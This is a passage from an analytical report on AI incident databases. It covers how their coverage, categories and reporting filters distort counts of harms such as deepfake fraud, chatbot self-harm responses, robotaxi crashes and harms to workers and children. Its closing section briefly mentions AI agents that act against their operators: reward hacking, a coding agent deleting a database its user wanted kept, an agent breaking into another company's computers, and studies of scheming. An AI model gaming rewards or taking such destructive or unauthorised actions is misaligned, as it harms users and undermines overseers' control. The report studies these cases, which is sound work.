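There is no direct evidence that biased decisions have become less common. To find out, researchers would need to test the same kinds of system repeatedly and compare error rates across groups. For now, reduced visibility seems the better explanation, although some systems may well have improved. Mylius told Booth that harms such as the erosion of rights are less obvious in individual incidents but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

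### Delusions and dependence

Some harms to chatbot users do not fit under error, hallucination or bias. A user might come to believe that strangers are following him, and a chatbot might agree with him every day for months. The false belief started with the user, and the chatbot may be behaving as it usually does and treating him no worse than anyone else. Another user might receive accurate, friendly answers and gradually stop seeing friends. In both cases the harm comes from the user's relationship with the chatbot, and no single answer need have caused it.

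MIT puts such cases in the human-computer interaction domain. Its first subdomain, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers emotional or practical dependence on AI systems, inappropriate relationships with them and misplaced trust in them, for instance in a medical emergency. The second covers loss of human agency, as when people leave important decisions to AI and feel less able to direct their own lives.

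The human-computer interaction domain is small, with 42 incidents in June 2026, but it seems to be growing. The 2025 figures that Booth reported, which include the delusion cases, suggest growth, and so do the totals. This domain and the socioeconomic one together had 40 incidents in the older data and 66 by June 2026, an increase of 65 percent, compared with 52 percent for the AIID as a whole. Most of that increase probably came from human-computer interaction, because the MIT AI Risk Repository had found no more than three socioeconomic incidents in any year.

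Even 42 incidents may be an undercount, because the classifier can put similar cases in other domains. If a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself, the incident could count as toxic content, since that subdomain includes harmful advice. If the chatbot gives him false medical information and he trusts it, the incident could also reasonably count as misinformation. A researcher studying harm to chatbot users therefore has to search all three domains and read the entries.

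## Do the databases agree with one another?

The AIID and the AIM agree on the main changes of recent years. In both, deepfakes and fraud have become more prominent, and self-driving cars make up a smaller share of entries. They differ on how common each type of harm is, and their categories do not match well enough to show which is more accurate. Both rely on the news, so a trend that appears in both may partly reflect changes in what journalists cover.

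### What the AIM shows

In a study published on 16 February 2026, the OECD sorted the AIM's 14 themes by whether their share of coverage was growing, shrinking or fluctuating.

According to a news summary of the study, the number of reports per month rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Synthetic media accounted for more than 14 percent of incidents in 2025. The share involving self-driving cars fell from nearly 18 percent to under 8 percent. Themes related to elections and geopolitics peaked at more than 20 percent. They presumably belong to the group that comes and goes, because elections and conflicts are intermittent.

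If the percentages for self-driving cars refer to 2022 and 2025, they imply that reports rose from about 16 a month to about 25, even though their share fell.

A single subject can also take up much of the list for a few days. In early December 2026, six of the 20 newest entries on the OECD's live list concerned fears that AI would help to break encryption. Two covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The other four were about a fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a decision by Google and Mozilla to drop an encryption standard, the cost of upgrades for banks, and the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The AIM labelled all six as hazards. A count of themes that week would have shown a surge in encryption risks, although most of the entries described reactions to warnings from governments and technology companies.

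It is unclear whether the monthly number of incidents has kept rising since January 2026, when it peaked at 435. The AIM's live list had about 19,660 entries in early December, roughly 790 more than on 7 November, but this total includes hazards. Incidents made up 63 percent of the AIM's entries in spring 2026, but only eight of the 20 newest entries in December. Depending on which proportion is more typical, the AIM added between about 300 and 500 incidents in those four weeks, so November could have been a record month or an ordinary one.

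### Why the share of harm stories can fall

The OECD says on its live page that incidents have received more media attention lately but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) described the share as stable. The share could have fallen or stayed stable while the number of reports more than tripled, because news about AI has grown too.

Reports grew from 92 to 324 a month, a factor of 3.5. If AI news as a whole grew by more than that, the share of harm stories fell. The AIM retrieves about 1,000 AI-related events a day, or 30,000 a month, so 324 would be about 1 percent. The share was higher in 2022 if the AIM found fewer than about 8,500 such events a month then, which is plausible because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that year. The calculation is rough because some of the 30,000 events have little to do with AI.

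A fall in the share of AI news stories that report harm would not show that AI had become safer, because AI news also covers product launches, investments and stock prices. If a stock market boom doubles business coverage, the share of harm stories falls even if just as many people are hurt.

To find out whether AI has become safer, researchers need to compare harm with use. Mengesha and colleagues attempted this for chatbots and self-harm in the United States:

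| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds, but the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. These are estimates based largely on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which the researchers extended to other chatbots. They gave the overall pattern of growing use and falling harm per conversation a probability of only 59 percent. The comparison is still more informative than the share of news stories, because its denominator is the number of conversations in which the harm could have happened.

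### Similar trends, different categories

Stanford HAI noted that the AIID and the AIM both show a sharp increase in incidents, although the two databases collect incidents differently. Both also show several of the same changes in the types of incidents recorded. For example, deepfake video has overtaken self-driving cars in the AIID, and synthetic media is among the most prominent themes in the AIM.

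The percentages are much further apart. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of the AIID's incidents, while synthetic media made up a little over 14 percent of the AIM's in 2025. The databases may not really disagree, because the AIID figure is based on the system involved and the AIM figure on the subject of the story. The AIM could place a deepfake of a child under child safety and a deepfake of a candidate under elections, and neither would count toward the 14 percent.

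*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares what the main collections record:

| Collection | What one record covers | What the record describes |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An incident linked to public reports | Harms, with optional CSET and GMF labels |
| AIM | An incident or hazard, based on a group of news articles | Harm, severity, people affected and place |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy from public sources | Risk, harm, sector, system and governance |
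| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AIID incident with new labels | Cause, risk domain and severity |

The AIM has no equivalent of MIT's label for intent, so researchers cannot directly compare its share of deliberate misuse with the 38 percent in the AIID. They would first have to classify the AIM's entries by MIT's scheme, or the AIID's by the OECD's themes.

A shared classification scheme would make the databases easier to compare, but it would not be enough to make their totals comparable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The AIID and the AIM could use identical labels and still produce different totals if they counted recurring failures differently.

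The databases are otherwise closer than their definitions suggest. In Miaoli, Taiwan, a scammer used AI-generated photos to ask an 81-year-old man for money towards a funeral, but bank staff and police recognised the images as fake and he lost nothing. The AIM lists this near miss as an incident, and the AIID would too.

### One question about children

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by classifying entries from several databases under the same scheme. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* did this for 1,331 incidents that harmed children or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

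Two researchers independently coded each incident for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the main failure behind it. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion. The harms to children were:

| Harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 |
| Psychological harm | 409 |
| Loss of autonomy | 135 |
| Physical harm and damage to health | 85 |
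| Privacy, identity and information security | 75 |
| Six smaller categories | 40 |
| Not enough information to assign a category | 112 |

Sexual images and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and made up most of the largest category. The psychological harms were more varied and included compulsive use, self-harm and exposure to disturbing content.

The coders could record only one harm of each kind per incident, so some of these totals depend on the coding rules. A 14-year-old died by suicide in 2024 after a months-long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. The coders recorded the death as physical harm, not psychological harm. In another case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The coders recorded a loss of autonomy because he was not physically injured.

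Failures in how people and organisations used or supervised AI were the most common, with 779 incidents. This group includes companies that broke rules on children's data and chatbots that discussed unsuitable topics with children. Misuse accounted for 297 incidents, technical failures for 196, and poor handling of private data for 59. Only 47 of the technical failures were hallucinations.

The failure counts are less reliable than the harm counts. On a random sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement before discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. By convention, researchers want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions and treat results between 0.67 and 0.80 as tentative. The coders found it particularly hard to separate violations of social norms from breaches of rules, and careless use from malicious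 use.

Misuse made up 22 percent of these incidents, compared with 38 percent of those in the AIID. Much of this gap comes from differences in definitions. Of the 447 sexual incidents, the coders attributed 100 to malicious use, 138 to violations of social norms and 78 to breaches of rules. MIT's classifier would probably label many of the 447 as misuse and might put some under toxic content. If it labeled all of them as misuse, the share of misuse would rise to more than 40 percent.

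The study cannot show whether the three databases agree about children, because its totals combine all three and 86 percent of the incidents came from the AIM. Moving all 47 AIID incidents from one category to another would change each category's share by at most four percentage points.

In spring 2026 the AIM had about ten times as many entries as the AIID, but it supplied 24 times as many incidents to this study. The AIM may have better coverage of harms to children. Duplicates may be another reason. The researchers removed those they found, but warned that the databases may record related events separately. If they kept the AIM's version when a case appeared in more than one database, the AIID's count of 47 would also understate how many relevant incidents it contains.

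### One question about workers

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, used data from 1 August 2024 from both databases to study harm to workers. The AIM already labelled incidents that affect workers, and Ledford used this label to find 600 incidents in the United States since the start of 2023, with 6,744 news reports.

The AIID had no such label. Ledford searched the text of its reports for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death" and found 126 incidents. Ledford read them and kept the 57 in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk on the job.

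The results depended on the search terms, because broad terms match many irrelevant incidents and narrow terms miss relevant ones. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were, partly because that word also appears in stories about payments to consumers.

The totals of 600 and 57 do not fairly measure how much each database contains, because the AIM figure covers one country and 19 months and the AIID figure covers the whole database. Ledford also excluded speculation from the AIID set, but the AIM's label included it. In the AIM, 35 percent of worker-related incidents are marked as a "future threat", compared with 25 percent of all incidents. Removing the worker-related future threats would leave about 390 incidents, still nearly seven times as many as in the AIID set.

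The databases also differed in the kinds of work their incidents involved. The AIM's worker-related incidents were concentrated in the arts and entertainment, and 70 percent of the incidents in that field were future threats. Many concerned copyright or the use of someone's likeness, issues that Hollywood strikes had brought into the news. The incidents that Ledford found in the AIID included warehouse injuries, biased hiring software and unpredictable shifts. Policymakers who consulted only one database might therefore give priority to actors and writers if they used the AIM, or to warehouse workers and job applicants if they used the AIID.

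The OECD changed how it classifies entries in November 2024, so these percentages describe an older version of the AIM. The label for workers is still broad, however. Two of the 20 newest entries in December 2026 had it, and neither described an employee whom AI harmed at work. One was about a Vietnamese fabric brand that reportedly used ChatGPT to copy a designer's work, and the other was about Bill Gates warning the US Congress that AI could eliminate many jobs.

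Ledford concluded that neither database represents harm to workers well enough to guide policy. The comparison supports this, because users of the AIM have to remove predictions and loosely related stories, and users of the AIID have to guess which words journalists used.

### One question about what happens afterwards

The databases agree most closely on how people and organisations respond to incidents. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 7,027 entries from the AIM, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AIID. They took one news article for each entry, used a language model to list the responses mentioned in the article, such as an apology, a lawsuit or the withdrawal of a product, and sorted these responses into 32 types.

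Nine of these types were additions to an earlier list of safety measures, because the earlier list had no suitable place for responses such as court action, compensation and denial. Their share of all responses was similar in each database:

| Database | Share of responses in the nine added types |
|---|---|
| AIID | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC | 37.1% |
| AIM | 41.9% |

This comparison is a better test of agreement than the study of children, because Popchanovska and colleagues used the same method for each database and reported the results separately. The language model was fairly accurate. A second model checked 375 extracted statements and rated 87 percent of them as faithful to the article.

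But the researchers did not remove incidents that appeared in more than one database, so some of the agreement may come from counting the same event two or three times. Even if every event were different, the results could be similar because of what the news covers. Lawsuits and fines are public, but a company may retrain a faulty model without telling anyone, so all three databases could overstate legal action relative to technical fixes.

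### What agreement is worth

Agreement between the AIID and the AIM helps rule out errors that affect only one of them. The AIID's rise in deepfakes could, in principle, have come from its editors' searches for scams in south-eastern Europe. Those searches do not affect which stories the AIM finds, so they cannot explain a similar rise there. Likewise, a mistake by the AIM's language models would not affect the decisions of the AIID's human editors.

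Agreement between the databases does not rule out errors that affect both. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on largely the same sources. If newspapers become more interested in deepfakes, both databases will record more of them, even if the number of deepfakes stays the same. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledged that deepfake scams are prominent among its new entries because they are prominent in the news.

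The AIID can also influence the news that the AIM draws on. An earlier AIID roundup described deepfake fraud as a standard business model, and *The Guardian* took up this analysis in a February 2026 article on the industrial scale of such fraud. If the AIM created an entry from that article, the entry would look like independent support for the AIID's analysis, even though it repeated that analysis.

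Shared sources also make it difficult to estimate how many incidents both databases miss. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the total number of cases in a population by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose one list has 50 cases, the other has 40, and 10 appear on both. The second list contains a fifth of the cases on the first, so if the lists are independent, it probably contains about a fifth of all cases. Since it has 40 cases, the estimated total is 200. But if both lists come from the same newspapers, famous cases will appear on both and obscure ones on neither, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total will be too small.

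Sources that do not depend on the press would provide better confirmation, and the few that exist give mixed results. The Internet Watch Foundation's video count is consistent with the rise in deepfakes, but Charlotin's court register does not match the AIID's growing number of entries on invented citations.

Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed organisations about whether they had experienced AI incidents, using the OECD's definition. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 percent had, although the AIID's yearly total rose by 55 percent between those years. Among the affected organisations, the share with three to five incidents grew from 30 to 50 percent. The survey did not include China and would miss most scams against private individuals, but it suggests that incidents within companies became more frequent mainly where they were already happening. Neither database's yearly total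 could show this pattern.

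## Which harms never reach the databases?

The AIID and the AIM can agree or disagree only about harms that someone has reported. To reach either one, a harm has to get through what Mengesha and colleagues describe as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone can notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises that AI caused it.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
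4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definitions.

Biased decisions like those of the COMPAS court algorithm may never pass the first filter, because no defendant could have discovered the bias from a single score. Cyberattacks often don't pass the second. The telecoms company Verizon counted 1,300 confirmed data breaches at financial and insurance firms in the year to October 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues found no source that separates such breaches by how much AI the attackers used. Their search of the AIID for AI-enabled breaches at large financial organisations in the same year found two entries. The small number of cyberattacks in the AIID is therefore weak evidence that AI-assisted attacks are rare.

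Companies withhold many records at the fourth filter. Developers can collect detailed data on their own systems' failures, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot study records a company keeps internal. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that confidentiality rules can also stop professional developers from sharing what an AI agent did.

New reporting laws may not add many of these harms to the databases. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's law on frontier AI requires a few large developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. Neither law requires anyone to publish the reports, so a harm reported to a regulator may never appear in a public database.

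### How the filters multiply

To see how much the filters can distort the record, consider an invented example of two equally common harms. A dramatic death after conversations with a chatbot has a 0.9 probability of passing each filter, while the slow damage that a credit-scoring model does to people's finances has a 0.3 probability.

| | Chance at each filter | Chance of passing all six | Entries per 100,000 harms |
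|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot death | 0.9 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 | About 53,000 |
| Credit-scoring harm | 0.3 | 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007 | About 73 |

If deaths and credit harms were equally common, but deaths were three times as likely to pass each of six filters, deaths would outnumber credit harms in the database by 729 (3⁶) to 1.

Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and they would differ from filter to filter. Once a newspaper has reported on an unfair credit model, a database editor would probably accept the story, so most of the loss would occur earlier. The ratio also depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the credit harm had a 0.8 chance of passing each filter, recorded deaths would outnumber recorded credit harms by only about two to one.

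### Which harms get through

A harm is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, new, clearly due to AI and reported in English. It is also more likely to be recorded if the victim is an individual with the money and confidence to speak out, as in the Westfield case, where one girl and her mother campaigned for new laws. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media until the company has to issue a statement.

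Other harms reach the databases only with effort. Biased decisions may become public because someone can afford to sue, and governments may keep terrorism cases quiet for national security reasons. The least visible harms are slow, spread over many people and hard to trace to AI. The researchers imagine a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

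*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations.

Databases also have gaps in their coverage of harm to children. None of the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes a child's own account, because every case came through a journalist, a party to a lawsuit, a regulator or a platform. According to the paper, databases probably undercount growing dependence on chatbots, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems, because these rarely produce a single event to report.

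The MIT AI Risk Repository's category for socioeconomic and environmental harms has no more than three incidents in any year, which is the clearest sign that some harms never reach the databases. Declining job quality, for example, can affect thousands of workers without producing one event that a reporter would cover.

The category's size does not show whether such harms are rare, and the filters give good reason to suspect that they are just hard to record. Journalists do cover some of them, including the effect of data centres on US farmland, which the AIM recorded from news coverage. But that entry describes a national trend, and the AIID's editors would need an identifiable case. At least some of these harms are therefore missing because of the last filter, the definition of an incident, and more news coverage alone would not change that.

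### What companies tell investors

Researchers could find harms that journalists missed if companies described their AI failures in official documents. Companies listed on US stock exchanges file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checked whether incidents already in the AIID appeared in these reports.

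They began with 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 398 named only individuals or generic actors, and in another 400 the researchers could not identify the company with enough confidence. They also left out private companies, foreign-listed companies and some that had left the stock exchange. That left 307 incidents involving 21 US-listed companies. For each one, they searched the company's annual and quarterly reports, and its notices of major events, for the following 12 months:

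| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 194 of the 278 cases, it covered either the technology or the type of harm, but not both. It covered both in the other 84.

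Two of the four incidents that companies described were very costly. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment linked to Cruise, its self-driving car company. But in their filings, companies identified none of the 70 incidents about misinformation or harmful content and none of the 57 about errors by generative AI.

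These results are not evidence that companies broke the law. Securities rules require companies to disclose what would matter to investors, and a false answer that harms one user may have no effect on Alphabet's profits. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents in some form and four of the 215 in the lowest group, which is too few to show whether they disclose severe incidents more often.

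The searches probably missed few disclosures. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no overlooked disclosure, though a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 7 percent. The distinction between the top two rows is less certain. A second coder disagreed with all three labels in the legal group, and the researchers later moved one of those cases into the first group.

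An investor who relied on filings instead of news would have found about one in 77 of these incidents. Because the study started from a news-based list, it could not count incidents that reached neither the press nor the filings. Incidents that journalists missed are probably even less likely to appear in filings, unless they were expensive.

Four famous companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, accounted for 238 of the 307 matched incidents. Many other AI companies do not file with the SEC. One of them, OpenAI, is linked to more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet, according to *Whose Risks Count?*. The paper notes that when a filing leaves out an incident, outsiders cannot tell whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company did not disclose the cost.

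### Crashes that companies must report

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where researchers can compare the AIID with a compulsory record. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued in 2021 by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires certain manufacturers and operators to report a crash if it caused an injury or certain kinds of property damage and an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

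Espeland (2026), who works at NHTSA, counted 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which such a system was engaged. For 2019 to 2026, Chincholikar and Chawla traced 17 AIID incidents to Alphabet through its robotaxi company Waymo and 12 to General Motors through Cruise. The four years of compulsory reports contain about 50 times as many events as the AIID entries on these two companies, which cover more than seven years. The comparison is rough because the AIID also covers other companies' cars.

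The AI Incident Database's (AIID) *Autonomous vehicle systems* page also includes events other than crashes, such as robotaxis that honked all night in San Francisco and a passenger who was trapped when two men blocked her car and demanded her contact details. Another entry covers at least 19 times that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. The OECD's AIM also combines events in single entries, such as *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* (2026), which covers 16 crashes.

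The compulsory record would leave out the honking and the trapped passenger, because nothing collided. Commenters suggested that companies should report near misses too, but NHTSA rejected the idea in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because it would mean more work for companies. NHTSA estimates that the reports already take companies 19,208 hours a year. The AIID is therefore useful for finding unusual problems with self-driving cars, but not for counting their crashes.

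The compulsory data can also show how the number of crashes changed relative to the distance driven. Mengesha and colleagues combined the crash reports, most of which concern property damage, with their own estimates of mileage:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 |

Crashes almost doubled, but miles driven more than tripled, so the crash rate fell by about 40 percent. A newspaper that reported only the first row could suggest that the cars had become more dangerous. The table does not compare the cars with human drivers, who might have had more or fewer crashes on the same journeys.

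The mileage is the weakest part of this comparison, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how far their cars drive. For 2025, the researchers scaled Waymo's published milestones up to the whole industry. They had two estimates of Waymo's share, 49 percent of the miles and 68 percent of the crash reports, and averaged the results. The first estimate alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the second about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the choice of estimate does not explain the fall.

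A change in the rules could explain part of it. From 16 June 2025, companies no longer had to report some minor crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, mainly those in which another vehicle hit the automated one. In most cases only one company now has to report each crash, whereas the old rules could produce several reports. Both changes would lower the total for 2025. But if the crash rate had stayed the same, the new rules would have had to remove about 740 reports in half a year, which seems unlikely.

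Even compulsory reporting misses incidents that companies never learn about. Cars with driver assistance, where a person must keep watching the road, usually belong to private owners. Some manufacturers learn about a crash only if the owner contacts them, while others receive data from the car almost immediately. NHTSA warns that a company with better data collection may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

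### Scams that victims report to the FBI

Fraud is one of the best-represented harms in the AIID, but most fraud cases are still missing from it. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for investment scams in which deepfakes cost US residents money and found 21 entries for 2025. That year, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses totaling $632 million.

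The FBI's figure is probably also far too low. The researchers cite a finding that only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. At that rate, 4,400 complaints would represent about 92,000 victims. This estimate is very rough because the surveys behind the 4.8 percent rate date from 2005 to 2017 and some victims may be wrong about whether the scammers used AI. The 21 AIID entries may also cover more than 21 victims.

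The AIID records more cases of misuse than of any other type of harm, even though contributors have found only a small fraction of misuse cases. The fraction they have found for other types of harm could be smaller or larger.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Conversations about suicide and self-harm are even harder to count, because they are private and most leave no public trace. The estimates of 2.4 million harmful chatbot responses in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 come from a chain of calculations. Mengesha and colleagues worked them out as follows:

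1. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in missing months by assuming steady growth.
2. They assumed that 18 percent of these users were in the United States. They then scaled the result up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
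3. They assumed that 0.15 percent of weekly users had a relevant conversation. For December 2025, this means about 365,000 people a week.
4. They added up the results for each year, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. They multiplied the conversations by the share of undesired responses, which they put at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

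Undesired responses grew by a factor of about 1.7 and relevant conversations by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.57 of its 2024 level. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7.)

The 0.15 percent and the response rates come from OpenAI, and the response rates are the least certain part of the estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company tested its models on conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high. OpenAI also counted any response that did not fully meet its standards as an error, so the errors may include milder faults than encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

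The trend could still be right if the difficult tests exaggerated every model's error rate by the same factor. But OpenAI's results differ on how much the models improved. In automated tests, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 77 percent of the time and the October version 91 percent, close to the rates that Mengesha and colleagues used. But mental health experts who compared answers found that the newer GPT-5 gave only 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model, whereas a fall from 60 percent to 8 percent would be a reduction of 87 percent.

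If the experts' figure is correct and the August version was somewhere between the two models, then by a rough calculation harm per conversation fell only to 70 to 80 percent of its 2024 level, and the total number of undesired responses more than doubled. Both trends would keep the same direction, but the improvement would be much smaller. The experts agreed with each other on 71 to 77 percent of responses.

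The estimate depends on several other assumptions:

- Users of other chatbots have these conversations as often as ChatGPT users, and receive bad responses as often. This became more important as ChatGPT's share of use fell to around 60 percent. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, and its characters tend to agree with users.
- The 0.15 percent, which OpenAI published in October 2025, also applies to 2024. If people confided in chatbots less often then, the 2024 totals are too high, but the share of bad responses does not change.
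- The 60 percent rate also applies to models older than GPT-4o, for which OpenAI gave no figures.
- Each user has one relevant conversation a week. Someone who has several counts only once, while a conversation that lasts several weeks may count more than once.

Allowing for rough errors in their estimates, the researchers gave a 10 percent probability to the opposite result, in which both use and harm per conversation rose. They gave a 32 percent probability that the data cannot settle the question.

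For 2025, the AIID had six entries on individuals who had died, harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. The estimate of 4 million counts responses, not injuries, and nobody knows how many of those responses led to an injury, so dividing it by six would not give the number of missing cases. Still, the comparison shows why a database of public events cannot measure this problem, and why Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too private to become news.

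### Can the trends still be right?

News-based databases have three main advantages. First, they can give a minimum, provided that researchers remove duplicates and general stories.

Second, news reports contain details that official data often lack. Companies that report crashes to NHTSA, for example, can ask the regulator to keep the crash descriptions confidential. AIID entries link to accounts of what happened, which can help researchers decide what to count in other sources.

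The third advantage is that trends may be reliable even if the totals are far too low. If a database records only one in 1,000 cases each year, the number of entries will still double when the true number doubles. This works only if the share of cases recorded stays the same from year to year.

One way to test that condition is to compare the AIID's growth with growth in other sources. Mengesha and colleagues collected suitable figures for three types of harm in the United States, including the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) list of wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition errors:

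| Harm | Years compared | AIID | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake investment scams | 2024 and 2025 | 13 and 21 entries | About 48,000 and 73,000 FBI complaints of investment fraud |
| Wrongful arrests | 2022 and 2024 | 6 and 6 entries | 2 and 2 cases on the ACLU's list |
| Chatbots and self-harm | 2024 and 2025 | 2 and 6 individual cases | An estimated 2.4 million and 4 million undesired responses |

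The scam figures fit the condition well, since the AIID's entries grew by a factor of 1.6 and the FBI's complaints by 1.5. But the complaints cover all investment fraud, with or without AI. If scammers used AI in a larger share of cases in 2025, AI-related fraud grew faster than the complaints, and the AIID may have recorded a smaller share of it than before.

The arrests are consistent with a constant chance too, but they are a weaker test because the ACLU's cases also became known through the press or the courts. The same arrests could therefore be missing from both lists.

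Self-harm cases do not fit this pattern, because they tripled in the AIID while the estimated number of undesired responses grew by a factor of 1.7. If serious cases grew in line with undesired responses, the chance that a serious case was recorded rose by about 80 percent in a year. There were only two cases in 2024, so this increase could easily be due to chance, but publicity around lawsuits against chatbot companies could also have caused it.

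In other cases, there is stronger evidence that the chance of an incident being recorded has changed. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, and attributed this to limited data collection, not a fall in incidents. The eightfold rise in malicious use that Booth reported starts in 2022, so if the AIID missed an unusually large number of cases that year, the rise looks bigger than it was. Editors may since have added some of the missing incidents. Invented court citations are another example, since the AIID's new entries increased in 2026 while the specialised court register recorded fewer cases each quarter.

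The chance that a harm is recorded can also rise or fall over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses the AIID in an index of AI incidents, predicts that public interest in AI will increase the number of reports. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering ordinary failures. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, in which case the AIID understates the growth in harm. The paper measures neither effect, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

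Such changes most affect the entry counts of the least visible harms. In the invented example, suppose the credit-scoring harm's chance of passing each filter rises from 0.3 to 0.4, perhaps because more reporters learn how to investigate algorithms. Its entries would grow more than fivefold even if the harm itself did not change. The chatbot deaths already have a 0.9 chance of passing each filter, so even perfect reporting could not double their entries.

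Even a constant chance of being recorded would preserve only the trend within each type of harm. If both harms in the example doubled, their entries would double too, and the database would still contain 729 deaths for every credit case.

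## Where do misbehaving AI agents appear in the record?

Until the summer of 2026, the AIID contained very few cases in which an AI system acted against the intentions of the people running it. More appeared over the next few months, mainly because AI companies began to publish what their models had done. Most of these cases involve AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a command line.

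### A category with at most eight incidents

MIT's taxonomy has a subdomain for misbehaving AI agents, number 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The AI Incident Database defines it as covering systems that act against ethical standards or the goals of their designers or users. One possible cause given in the definition is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted.

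In the version of the data with 988 incidents, subdomain 7.1 had at most eight, less than 1 percent of the total, and may have had none. All but eight of the system failures in that version were failures of capability or robustness. Each of those eight belongs either to 7.1 or to one of three other subdomains, which cover dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency and the welfare of AI systems. The AIID's page gives counts only for the five largest subdomains, so it does not show which incidents these were.

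Some relevant cases may be in other subdomains. If a coding agent deletes a database that its user wanted to keep, the classifier could choose 7.1 because the agent acted against the user's wishes, or 7.3 because it did its job badly. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, "dangerous capabilities" would also be a reasonable choice.

The tracker's timing label may be a better guide. MIT counts a system as deployed once end users have it, and many of the agents in the 2026 cases were models that developers were still testing. Only about 2 percent of incidents in earlier versions of the data had the "pre-deployment" label, so a rise would be easy to notice. But the latest full export dates from 10 June 2026, a month before the intrusion that began the main wave of disclosures.

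### A search of social media

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for such cases on social media instead of in the news. For *Scheming in the wild*, its researchers searched X for posts in which people shared their exchanges with AI systems between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Software did most of the work:

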